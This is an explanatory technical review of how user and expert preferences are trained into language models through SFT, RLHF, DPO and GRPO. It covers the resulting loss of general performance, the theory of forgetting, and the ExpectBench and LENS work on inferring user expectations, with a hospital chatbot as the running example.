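# Training User Expectations and Expert Preferences into AI Models, and What It Costs in General Performance

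## How expectations become training signals

Developers usually train a large language model, a program that produces text, in two rounds. The first uses a very large body of writing and gives the model general ability. The second uses a much smaller body of human judgement about what a good answer looks like, which can come from ordinary users, paid raters or members of a profession. Suppose a hospital licenses a general chatbot and wants it to answer patients as its own physicians would. When a parent writes that a child has a fever, the physicians want the chatbot to ask the child's age before it offers any advice. The hospital's staff also use the chatbot to draft referral letters and write small programs that tidy up appointment data, and they don't want it to get worse at either task. Whether the hospital can have all of this depends on how the physicians' judgement is trained into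 the model and what else that training changes.

### From raw text to preferred answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Pre-training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, until the model predicts ordinary text well. The resulting model encodes a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a pre-trained model that continues a question about the capital of France with more questions about capitals.

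Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this by training the model to imitate good answers. Developers collect prompts with good answers and continue next-token training, but the model now learns to predict only the answers. The hospital's physicians might write a few thousand replies. Each reply shows the model one acceptable answer, but doesn't show which other answers would have been worse.

A physician reads two answers to the same prompt and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected, which makes a preference pair. Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model altered to output a single score for each answer. Training adjusts the reward model to score the chosen answer above the rejected one. The gap between two scores gives the predicted probability that a rater would pick the higher-scoring answer, which is 73 percent for a gap of one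 and 88 percent for a gap of two. A gap of zero means a rater is equally likely to pick either answer. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model only approximates the physicians' judgments, and a model trained hard to raise its score drifts towards answers that score well but read badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score, proportional to the KL divergence between the model in training and the reference model, which is the model before this training began. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution over answers differs from another. Suppose the reference model responds to the fever message with general advice 90 percent of the time and a question about age 10 percent of the time, and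 that after training the split is even. The divergence is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. It would be zero if nothing had changed. A coefficient, β, sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty applies to the prompts used in training and does not directly constrain the model's response to a programming question that was not among them.

This kind of reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning the model learns from answers it has just produced. SFT on prose written by physicians is off-policy, because it trains the model towards text it might rarely write on its own.

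Two later methods simplify the procedure. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method of that name (DPO), which needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It trains directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one while limiting drift from the reference model. Developers generally collect the pairs beforehand, so DPO is off-policy unless they take extra steps. According to Lambert, DPO performed slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons, though the choice of data often matters more than the algorithm. The original paper left open how a DPO-trained model behaves on prompts unlike those in its training pairs, which the hospital needs to know for both its letters and its code.

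*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced the other method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The previous standard algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), uses a second network, often as large as the model itself, to estimate the score to expect. GRPO drops that network and instead uses the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt. If two answers score 4 out of 10 and two score 8, the average is 6 and the standard deviation is 2. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the weaker pair −1 and the stronger pair +1, and training makes the stronger pair more likely.

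### Whose expectations, and in what form

A user expectation is what a person hopes to get from a reply, and people often leave it unstated until a disappointing answer prompts them to follow up. The worried parent may hope for reassurance. Patients as a group may favour long, warm replies. The hospital may want patients directed to its own clinic, while its physicians apply the standards of their profession and want the question about age. The physicians' view is an expert preference, which is a qualified specialist's judgement that one answer is better than another or that it meets a stated standard.

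One reply cannot always satisfy all of these people. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe a business that wants a model to keep users on its platform for as long as possible, which the users may not want. They think nobody can train one system to match everyone's preferences at once. They also note that the raters who judged their model's answers had not written the prompts and had to guess what each user wanted.

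The judgement also has to be in a form that a training algorithm can use. Example answers are rich in detail but slow to write. Preference pairs are quicker to produce, but they don't record the reason for each choice. If a physician rejects an answer, the pair doesn't show whether the problem was a wrong dose or a cold tone. Rubrics make the reasons explicit as a list of checkable criteria, such as "asks the child's age" or "says when to seek urgent care". A grader, often another language model, checks an answer against each item and adds up the points, and the total can serve as the reward in GRPO. Written principles are more general than rubrics. Specialists or developers write rules of conduct in prose, and a model applies them when it compares or revises answers. Anthropic trained its Claude models partly in this way, under the name Constitutional AI. More general forms take less of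 the specialists' time but leave more to the grader's interpretation.

### What can get worse

General performance means results outside the trained domain, and it covers three things. Test scores come from questions with known answers in subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Open-ended helpfulness is the quality of free-form work like the referral letter, which a person or a judging model has to assess. Safe conduct includes declining dangerous requests and keeping abuse out of replies.

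Training can preserve one of these and damage another. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes how models fine-tuned to give constrained outputs, such as yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers, could lose some of their ability to write coherent free text. A hospital that trained its chatbot to sort messages into urgent and not urgent might find that it sorted them very well but wrote worse letters. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the training data contains nothing harmful. In their initial experiments, safety results also varied surprisingly with trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. *Safety Measurements* found that the same harmless fine-tuning could appear to raise or lower safety, depending on the benchmark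 and the evaluator. A single safety score before training and another after it are therefore weak evidence that training made a model safer or less safe.

For test scores there is a simple pair of measures, which Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, set out formally. Let C be a model's average score on a set of general benchmarks, and let A be its preference accuracy: the share of held-out preference pairs (pairs kept out of training) in which the model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Then

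- forgetting: F = C(before) − C(after)
- alignment gain: R = A(after) − A(before)

A positive F means general performance fell, and a positive R means preference accuracy rose. One run used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on pairs about harmlessness. The model's score on five general benchmarks fell from 76.86 to 71.44, so F was 5.42 points. Its preference accuracy rose from 45.25 to 53.92 percent, so R was 8.67 points.

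Both measures leave things out. Because C is an average, F would be zero if a model's coding score fell by 20 points and its scores on four other tests each rose by 5, even though the hospital's programmers would be worse off. R measures how a model ranks two answers it did not write, and a model can rank well without writing well. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax by the same subtraction as F, but it uses the pre-trained model as its baseline. Kim and colleagues use a model that has already learned to follow instructions, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

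### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

The loss in general performance became known as the "alignment tax" through InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built from GPT-3, a pre-trained model with up to 175 billion parameters. They hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly through a screening test on sensitive prompts. About 13,000 prompts had example answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and these rankings trained the reward model. A further 31,000 prompts, all from OpenAI's customers, had no human labels and were used for reinforcement learning with PPO.

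The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons, and even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. But InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests. The table gives scores for the largest models when each prompt included a few worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | After reinforcement learning | With pre-training data mixed in |
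|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP (reasoning over a paragraph) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |

Ouyang and colleagues used the term "alignment tax" for the general ability that a model loses when developers train it to follow human preferences. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that this loss matters because people are less likely to adopt an alignment technique that makes models worse at tasks they care about.

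The last column shows the remedy, which was to pair each reinforcement learning update with an ordinary next-token update on text from GPT-3's original training data. The team used eight pre-training examples for every reinforcement learning episode. They also tried a simpler remedy on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising β, the weight on the KL penalty. Even at a hundred times its default value, the penalty did not undo the losses, and the reward fell sharply. This was probably because the penalty held the model near its old behaviour only on customers' prompts, which looked little like the tests. Pre-training text covers a much wider range of material than those prompts.

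Mixing in pre-training data only partly reversed the losses, and the extent of the recovery depends on the test format. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.53 on DROP. The score fell to 13.08 after reinforcement learning and recovered only to 15.23 with pre-training data mixed in. A model trained with SFT alone scored 15.79, so reinforcement learning was not the only source of loss. Mixing in pre-training data also lowered performance on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The share of answers both true and informative had risen from 25 percent in GPT-3 to 75 percent after reinforcement learning, but was 69 percent with the added data. The contractors' preferences hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only their ratings would have missed both the losses and the partial recovery.

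InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, but more toxic text when instructed to be offensive, because it had become better at following instructions.

Preference training does not always reduce general performance. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that GRPO brought the model closer to human preferences and also raised benchmark scores, especially where SFT data were scarce. Lambert cites Tülu 3, an open model that kept its abilities across a broad set of other tasks after its developers ran the final reinforcement learning stage on mathematics prompts alone. Any loss in general performance therefore has to be measured for each combination of model, data and method.

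Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether they had fitted the model only to the tastes of the 40 contractors who supplied its training data. They recruited a second group of raters who had supplied no training data and taken no screening test, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. They also divided the original contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of raters in the excluded group with 69.6 percent accuracy, compared with 72.4 percent for raters whose data they had trained on. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time, which left little room for higher accuracy.

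That is good evidence that preferences carry over from one set of general raters to a similar set. Both sets came through the same two hiring channels, the original contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and most comparisons had a label from only one contractor. The contractors also had general instructions to skip items requiring expertise they lacked. A hospital could not infer from these results that a reward model trained on such raters' preferences would choose the same answers as its physicians.

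## Theory: why one trained preference changes other behaviour

A language model uses the same parameters to answer every prompt. When a hospital trains its chatbot to ask how old a feverish child is, each training step changes parameters that the chatbot also uses to write referral letters and code.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which deals with models that refuse harmless requests, describes this side effect with a formula from earlier work by Ren and Sutherland. Suppose one small training step uses prompt x with answer y. After some other prompt, x′, the log-probabilities of the first token change by approximately

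−η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y)

Here η is the step size. G is the error signal, which is large when the model's prediction is far from the training example's target. K measures how much the answers to the two prompts depend on the same parameters in the same way. If no parameter affects both, K is zero and the other prompt's answer does not change. A accounts for the constraint that probabilities sum to one, so raising one token's probability lowers others.

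The change can help or harm. A chatbot that learns to ask for a child's age might also start to flag missing details in referral letters, or to ask questions when staff wanted a finished letter. We could predict which from K, but computing it for every pair of prompts is impractical, and the formula becomes more complicated for whole answers because each token depends on the ones before it. Most of the theory therefore uses how much the model's answers change on the training prompts, which is easier to measure.

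### The objective and its optimum

Reinforcement learning from preferences maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence. For one prompt, let new(y) be the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, ref(y) the reference model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training maximises

average of r(y) − β × KL(new||ref)

where KL(new||ref) is the sum over all answers of new(y) × ln(new(y)/ref(y)). The distribution with the highest value is

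best(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Lambert derives the formula for best by first dividing the objective by −β, which turns it into something to minimise, the average of ln(new(y)/ref(y)) − r(y)/β. Adding and subtracting ln Z turns that into KL(new||best) − ln Z. Training cannot affect ln Z, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions match, so the minimum is at new = best.

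In the fever example, the reference model asked about age 10 percent of the time. Suppose asking adds one point of reward. With β at 1, the optimum multiplies the odds of asking by e, or about 2.72, which raises the probability to 23 percent. With β at 0.5 it rises to 45 percent, and with β at 0.1 to almost 100 percent. The result also depends heavily on the starting probability. If the reference model had asked about age one time in a million, the probability with β at 0.1 would rise to only about 2 percent.

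In this formula, each prompt has its own optimum, and the optimum for the fever message doesn't depend on the letters. A program that stored a separate table of answers for each prompt could reach that optimum without changing the letters. But a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, and the KL penalty covers only the training prompts. This is probably why raising β did not recover InstructGPT's lost test scores.

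What would protect the letters is a small KL divergence on the letters themselves. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the average reward on an old task can change by at most

B × √(H × D / 2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H the length of the answer in tokens, and D the average KL divergence per token on the old task. For a 200-token letter scored from 0 to 1, a divergence of 0.0001 per token limits the loss to 0.1. At 0.01 per token the limit is 1, which rules nothing out. A penalty on the new task's prompts gives similar protection only if they resemble the old task's prompts closely enough, and messages from worried parents don't look much like appointment data.

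### The DPO loss and its gradient

DPO starts from the same optimum and solves it for the reward:

r(y) = β × ln(best(y)/ref(y)) + β × ln Z

As with a reward model, the gap between two rewards gives the probability that a rater picks one answer over the other, which is σ(gap), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so they share Z, and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the model in training in place of the unknown optimum gives, for a chosen answer c and a rejected answer j,

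m = ln(new(c)/ref(c)) − ln(new(j)/ref(j))

loss = −ln σ(β × m)

The margin m measures how much the model has moved towards the chosen answer, relative to the rejected one, since training began. The gradient of the loss follows from the chain rule. The derivative of −ln σ(u) is −σ(−u), and the reference model's probabilities are constants, so

gradient = −β × σ(−β × m) × [∇ ln new(c) − ∇ ln new(j)]

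The bracket is a direction in parameter space, and stepping against the gradient makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The factor σ(−β × m) is the pair's weight. With β at 0.1, a pair with a margin of 20 has a weight of 0.12, while a pair whose margin has moved the wrong way, to −20, has a weight of 0.88. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the model has made little progress. In tests for *Direct Preference Optimization*, a version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

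At the start of training, the model and the reference model are identical, so m is zero and every pair has a weight of one half. The loss depends on how much the model improves on the reference model, so even pairs where the reference model already gave the chosen answer a far higher probability than the rejected one change the parameters.

The loss also depends only on the difference between the two answers. Lambert points out that DPO often makes both answers less likely, the rejected one more so, and that the lost probability must go to answers outside the training data. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls a related pattern the squeezing effect. Pushing down an unlikely token raises the raw scores of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely token gains most. The effect builds up late in training, when the rejected answers have become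 very unlikely. If a hospital trained a model against long general advice, the model could start giving some third reply more often, such as a bare instruction to call a doctor, even though no physician had marked that reply as good.

### Which preference pairs move the model most

Kim and colleagues used the gradient to predict which pairs do the most damage to general performance. They identified three features.

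The **reference margin** is the average log-probability per token that the reference model gives the chosen answer, minus the same average for the rejected answer. A large positive margin means the reference model already scores the rater's choice well above the rejected answer. Such a pair still starts with a weight of one half, so it changes the parameters while adding almost no information. A large negative margin means the reference model scores the rejected answer much higher, and reversing that order takes a large change.

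**Length difference.** The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so a long answer contributes more to m than a short one. Write r̄ for the average change in log-probability per token since training began. Then

m = (mean r̄ of the two answers) × (difference in length) + (difference in r̄) × (mean length)

Only the second term depends on whether the model treats the two answers differently per token. Suppose the hospital's chosen answer is a 10-token question about the child's age and the rejected one is 300 tokens of advice. If training lowers the log-probability of every token in both answers by 0.01, m rises by 3 − 0.1 = 2.9 and the loss falls, although the model has learned nothing about when to ask.

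Kim and colleagues compared the words in each pair with those in general test material using TF-IDF, a standard measure that gives more weight to distinctive words. They argued that shared vocabulary means shared parameters, so pairs would interfere with general tasks if their vocabulary overlapped a lot, but not if their wording was unusual.

They then tested the predictions on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each feature, they sorted the comparisons into five equal groups by predicted risk and trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each group. The table shows forgetting (F) and alignment gain (R), in points, for the lowest-risk and highest-risk groups.

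| Feature | F, lowest risk | F, highest risk | R, lowest risk | R, highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference margin | 0.08 | 3.48 | 3.33 | 1.75 |
| Length difference | 0.38 | 2.19 | 3.20 | 3.12 |
| Vocabulary overlap | 0.95 | 0.85 | 3.80 | 1.67 |

The predictions about margin and length held up, though for length, forgetting did not rise steadily across the middle groups. The prediction about vocabulary was half wrong. Pairs that shared many words caused no more forgetting than the others, but the model learned less than half as much from them. Shared words may be a poor guide to K, the overlap that matters in the theory.

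The highest-risk group in the margin result mixes pairs the model already agreed with and pairs it disagreed with. It is tilted towards agreement because Kim and colleagues had found agreement riskier, so their risk score counts a positive margin three times as heavily as a negative one of the same size. DPO's weighting may explain part of the asymmetry. For two 100-token answers with a reference margin of −1 per token, m must reach 100 before the chosen answer becomes the likelier one, but with β at 0.1 the pair's weight has already dropped below 1 percent when m is 50. DPO may often largely stop training on a strong disagreement before causing all the side effects that reversing it would bring.

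### Why reinforcement learning tends to stay close

Models with different distributions over answers can satisfy the same physician. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that on-policy reinforcement learning tends to find the satisfactory distribution nearest to the starting model's, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) moves the model toward its example answers, even if their distribution is further away.

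Suppose a base model gives two acceptable answers probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and an unacceptable answer 0.7. The reward is 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 otherwise, so any split between the two acceptable answers earns full marks. One option is to drop the unacceptable answer and scale up the others in proportion, to 2/3 and 1/3. Its cost is

KL(new||base) = 2/3 × ln((2/3)/0.2) + 1/3 × ln((1/3)/0.1) = ln(1/0.3) = 1.20 nats

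A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural. Another option is to copy only the second answer, as SFT would if every physician had written that one. This earns the same reward, but the KL divergence is ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats. Even copying only the first answer gives a divergence of ln(1/0.2) = 1.61 nats.

The proportional version is the cheapest possible. Let S be the set of acceptable answers and p(S) the total probability the base model gives them. For any distribution q that uses only acceptable answers,

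KL(q||base) = KL(q||base restricted to S) − ln p(S)

The second term is the same for every q, and the first is zero only for the proportional version. In the example, copying the second answer adds ln 3, or 1.10 nats, to the unavoidable 1.20 nats.

Shenfeld and colleagues then show why training would head there. They treat policy gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO, as two repeated steps. First, the model writes answers and training keeps the acceptable ones, in the same proportions as the current model produces them. Training then fits the parameters to those answers. Repeating these steps leads to the nearest fully acceptable distribution that the model can represent. SFT would reach the same distribution if its examples came in the same two-to-one ratio, so the difference between the methods lies in the source of the answers.

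Their experiments measure KL(base||new), while the theorem concerns KL(new||base). In the example, KL(base||new) is infinite for both options, because each gives zero probability to an answer the base model gives 0.7. Real models never reach exactly zero. If the proportional version leaves 1 percent on the unacceptable answer, KL(base||new) is 2.62 nats. Copying the second answer, with 1 percent left on each of the others, gives 3.34 nats. The proportional version has the lower KL in both directions here, but the values for one direction can't be used for the other.

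The theorem also assumes conditions that real training doesn't meet. The reward must be all-or-nothing, the set of possible answers must be finite, and each round of fitting must be nearly complete before the next begins. The distributions the model can represent must form a mathematically convenient family, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network's distributions generally don't.

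Incomplete fitting noticeably changes the result. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that GRPO widens the gap between acceptable answers, because the likelier one is sampled more often and so receives a larger update. Suppose the model in the example had a separate adjustable score for each answer and training followed the exact gradient in small steps. When the unacceptable answer had fallen to 7 percent, the acceptable ones would be at 80 and 13 percent, and the ratio between them would have grown from two-to-one to six-to-one. At worst, all the probability would end up on the likelier answer, a divergence of 1.61 nats from the original model, which is still less than the divergence from copying the less likely answer.

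An explicit KL penalty removes most of the ambiguity. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that an all-or-nothing reward has infinitely many optimal distributions and doesn't favour any of them. With a KL penalty whose weight shrinks towards zero, the optimum becomes the distribution that keeps correct answers in their original proportions. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) likewise proves that, under such a penalty, each correct answer gains probability in proportion to what it had at the start. The case for reinforcement learning is therefore strongest when developers keep the penalty, although Shenfeld and colleagues meant their argument to hold without it.

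Sampling from the model is also not enough by itself to keep the change small. In on-policy self-distillation, the model writes the answers, and a version of it that is given extra information provides a target for every token. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) proves that this generally moves the model further than necessary to reach the same success rate, because the targets push it towards particular wordings, whereas a single reward at the end is the same for any wording that succeeds.

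A second line of theory looks at how training moves probability between whole clusters of behaviour. SFT minimises KL(target||new), which heavily penalises a model for missing anything in the target. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(new||target), which lets a model cover only one cluster of good answers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared the two on simple bell curves and found that reinforcement learning forgot less when the starting distribution had several peaks, which is probably closer to a language model. SFT drew probability away from the old peak to cover the new target, while reinforcement learning shifted a nearby peak and left the old one mostly unchanged. When the starting distribution has one peak, reinforcement learning can forget more, as the two objectives might suggest.

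*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a formal version of this account. When old and new behaviour are far apart, reinforcement learning changes the old behaviour by an exponentially small amount. SFT on only new examples loses the old behaviour, but mixing in old examples prevents this. However, the theorem assumes that the target for reinforcement learning explicitly includes the old behaviour. The hospital's reward for fever messages doesn't cover letters or code, so the theorem doesn't establish whether the model would still write those as well as before.

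### Why valuable corrections may cost the most

If training makes a model always answer a given prompt acceptably, the model's KL divergence from the base model on that prompt is at least −ln p(S). This minimum depends only on p(S), the probability that the base model already gives an acceptable answer.

| Acceptable answers before training | Minimum cost, in nats |
|---|---|
| 30 percent | 1.20 |
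| 10 percent | 2.30 |
| 1 percent | 4.61 |
| 0.1 percent | 6.91 |

Physicians add most when they correct answers the chatbot would almost always have got wrong, rather than endorse what it would have written anyway. It might get them wrong because medical guidance changed after pre-training and most of the text it learned from gives the old advice. If larger changes on the trained prompts do more damage elsewhere, these corrections, which are at the bottom of the table, may also do the most damage. Strict standards have a similar effect, since each further requirement in a rubric shrinks the set of answers that earn full marks.

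On-policy training may be unable to make such a correction. Suppose GRPO samples 16 answers to a prompt and the model gives the right one 0.1 percent of the time. Only about 1.6 percent of groups will contain a right answer. If all wrong answers score the same, the other groups provide no training signal, because no answer scores above the group's average. The physicians would have to write the right answer themselves and use SFT, which lacks on-policy training's tendency to stay close to the original model.

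Some evidence from training supports this. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) identifies "confident conflicts" as a primary source of forgetting. These are tokens where the model puts nearly all its probability on one continuation but the training example has another. They often involve specific names or errors in the data, so the training algorithm could treat a physician's updated dose and a typing mistake the same way. *CFA* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on text usually caused little forgetting, but that teaching a model different meanings for arithmetic symbols cut its score on a school mathematics test from 25.5 to 13.8.

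Not every useful correction is of this kind. The chatbot already asked about age 10 percent of the time, so teaching it to ask consistently is a moderate change. Kim and colleagues also found agreement riskier than disagreement, so some of the decline in general performance caused by a preference dataset comes from pairs the hospital could leave out with little loss.

### What the theory leaves open

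None of these results predicts which abilities will suffer. A KL divergence on fever messages is a single number, and it can be the same whether a change makes the model worse at writing code or worse at writing letters. Shenfeld and colleagues write that they lack a mechanistic account of why larger shifts on a new task disrupt old knowledge. Their one clue comes from a small image classifier, where training steps that produced larger KL shifts also tended to point more directly towards higher error on the old task.

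How far a model moves during training may not be the right quantity for predicting forgetting. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports very different amounts of forgetting at almost equal drift. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), KL divergence and forgetting were positively related on one dataset and often negatively related on another.

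Generalisation bounds offer a firmer kind of guarantee, but for a narrower question. Such a bound is a proven minimum for a model's average score on new cases, given its score on the training cases. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained useful ones for a model with four billion parameters. For a score between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

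true score ≥ training score − (1 + 1/√n) × √[(C × ln 2 + 2 × ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)]

Here m is the number of training prompts, n is the number of answers sampled for each, and C is the size in bits of the change that training made to the model. Smaller changes give better guarantees because there are fewer of them, so one is less likely to fit the training data by luck. For example, a change that fits in a few thousand bits is unlikely to match half a million training prompts by luck.

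For a change of 8,000 bits (one kilobyte), with 64 answers per prompt and δ at 0.05, the penalty is about 0.08 with 500,000 prompts. With 5,000 prompts, which is closer to what a hospital's physicians could supply, the penalty rises to about 0.84, which makes the guarantee useless.

Ordinary training changes far too much to qualify. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), a summary of the same work, gives the necessary size as a few kilobytes. That is more than 500 times smaller than the smallest standard LoRA adapter, a common compact add-on to a model's parameters. Zhu and colleagues first trained a larger adapter, used it to teach a small one, and rounded the small one's numbers to a few allowed values. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percent above the base model's in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database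 queries, and within 6 to 11 percent of what the small adapters reached.

A program could check the answers in all four domains. If a grading model scored answers against a rubric instead, a bound of this kind would cover the grader's scores, which the physicians might disagree with. The bound would also cover only new prompts from the same source as the training prompts, so the hospital could learn something from it about next month's fever messages but nothing about its letters.

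Zhu and colleagues can extend the guarantee to a different kind of prompt only with labelled examples of that kind. The formula then no longer depends on how much training changed the model, and includes only the ordinary margin of error of a test. If the hospital samples 1,000 letters independently and scores each from 0 to 1, that margin is about 0.04 at 95 percent confidence.

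## Conversation logs: what users expect and whether a model can learn it

A hospital can ask its physicians what they want from a chatbot, but it has to learn most of its patients' expectations from their follow-up messages. For example, a parent who receives a page of general advice about fever might write back, "She's only eight weeks old, does that matter?", which shows what the first reply should have covered. People send public chatbots millions of follow-ups like this, and several research groups have tried to turn them into tests and training data.

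### Turning follow-ups into a test

In *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced ExpectBench, a benchmark made from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. They started with 4.8 million interactions and kept conversations of 3 to 15 turns in which a substantial request received a reply of at least 450 tokens. They removed coding and mathematics, where correctness is easier to define. They then used a language model to list what each user had hoped to get from the earlier reply, based on the follow-ups in the conversation. They instructed it not to restate the original request, add new tasks or guess at preferences the user had never expressed. The benchmark has 12,000 cases, split evenly between training and testing, with 34,876 expectations in total, or about 2.9 per case.

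In one case, a job applicant asked for a cover letter based on a résumé. Over seven follow-ups, the applicant asked for three paragraphs, a less grandiose tone, a witty joke and a mention of having just returned to America from China. The extracted list specifies a concise letter with some personality and subtle humour, evidence from the résumé, and a smooth mention of the return from China.

Six models answered the opening requests in the test set without seeing the follow-ups, and GPT-4o scored each answer against each expectation from 1 (not satisfied at all) to 5 (fully satisfied). GPT-4o's own answers scored highest, averaging 2.72, while the other five models averaged between 2.00 and 2.69. All six did better on coherence and consistency than on practicality and compliance (which covers accuracy and following directions), even though the latter made up a large share of what users asked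 for.

Li and colleagues also asked the models to predict the expectations from the opening request alone. With ten guesses per request, the best model predicted only about 40 percent of the expectations. They conclude that models fall short mainly because they don't infer what users value. But they did not measure how many a person would have guessed, and a stranger who read the applicant's request would probably not have predicted the joke.

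All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and nobody appears to have published ExpectBench scores for current ones. The nearest recent evidence is *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which used a different task. It tested whether 54 models could predict 42 people's answers to 100 multiple-choice questions about their own preferences, using four to six weeks of each person's daily logs. With no information about the person, the models averaged 34.8 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. With the full log, they averaged 47.2 percent, and the best model reached 55.0 percent. GPT-6 Astra reached 73.2 percent when it also had a profile of the person and a deliberately vague summary of their survey answers.

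Current models can therefore infer a fair amount about people whose history they have, but without it even a strong model has little information about the user. ExpectBench supplies only the opening request, so some of its 60 percent shortfall in prediction may reflect that missing information rather than a weakness of the models.

### Why low scores are partly built in

ExpectBench includes a conversation only if the user's follow-up raised something the first reply lacked, because a reply that fully satisfied the user would leave no expectations to score. The test therefore consists of points that an earlier version of ChatGPT missed, and similar models are likely to miss many of them too. For this reason, GPT-4o's average of 2.72 doesn't mean that it half-satisfies its users in general.

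The logs can't easily correct for this, because satisfied users seldom say so, and a user who leaves after one reply may be satisfied or may have given up. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) sorted WildChat messages by type. About 27 percent were opening requests, 40 percent were new requests, 27 percent were retries with some feedback, and 5 percent were retries without any. Only 1.25 percent expressed praise or satisfaction.

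The test conditions also lowered some scores. Li and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, but one of their sample expectations asks for an 800-word discussion. A follow-up may also express a wish that the user formed only after reading the first draft. For example, the applicant who asked for more personality then complained that the next version was too excited, and no single first reply could have reliably met both requests.

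ExpectBench is still useful for comparing two versions of one model, since both face the same biased set of cases.

### LENS: adding a signal about expectations

Li and colleagues wanted a model to take account of expectations without changing its parameters. Their method, LENS, adds two parts to the main model: an observer, which is a smaller language model, and a projector, which is a small trainable network. In the Llama version, the observer has one billion parameters and the main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has eight billion. It works as follows:

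1. The observer reads the user's request, with an instruction to summarise the user's implicit expectations in four tokens. Its internal representation of those tokens is a set of numbers, z.
2. The projector converts z into another set of numbers, h, in a form that the main model can process alongside the words of the request.
3. During training, the main model receives the request and h and tries to predict the expectations extracted from the follow-ups. The loss is −ln p(expectations | request, h). Training adjusts only the projector and leaves both language models frozen.
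4. In use, the main model receives a new request with its h and writes a reply.

Nothing in the training rewards a better reply, so LENS relies on the assumption that a signal that helps the main model list expectations will also help it meet them.

Li and colleagues compared LENS with two kinds of SFT. One trained the model to produce the lists of expectations, and the other trained it on answers GPT-4o wrote when given those expectations.

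| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.17 | 2.39 |
| SFT on lists of expectations | 2.21 | 2.39 |
| SFT on satisfying answers | 2.33 | 2.44 |
| LENS | 2.37 | 2.50 |

The gains are small. LENS raised Llama's score by 0.20 points, about 7 percent of the distance to full marks, and Llama still scored just below Mistral, which had no additional training. LENS beat SFT by only 0.04 points on satisfying answers. Li and colleagues report no margins of error or repeat training runs, so a lead that small could be due to chance. LENS helped most with presentation. Llama's score rose by 0.38 points for consistency but only 0.14 for practicality.

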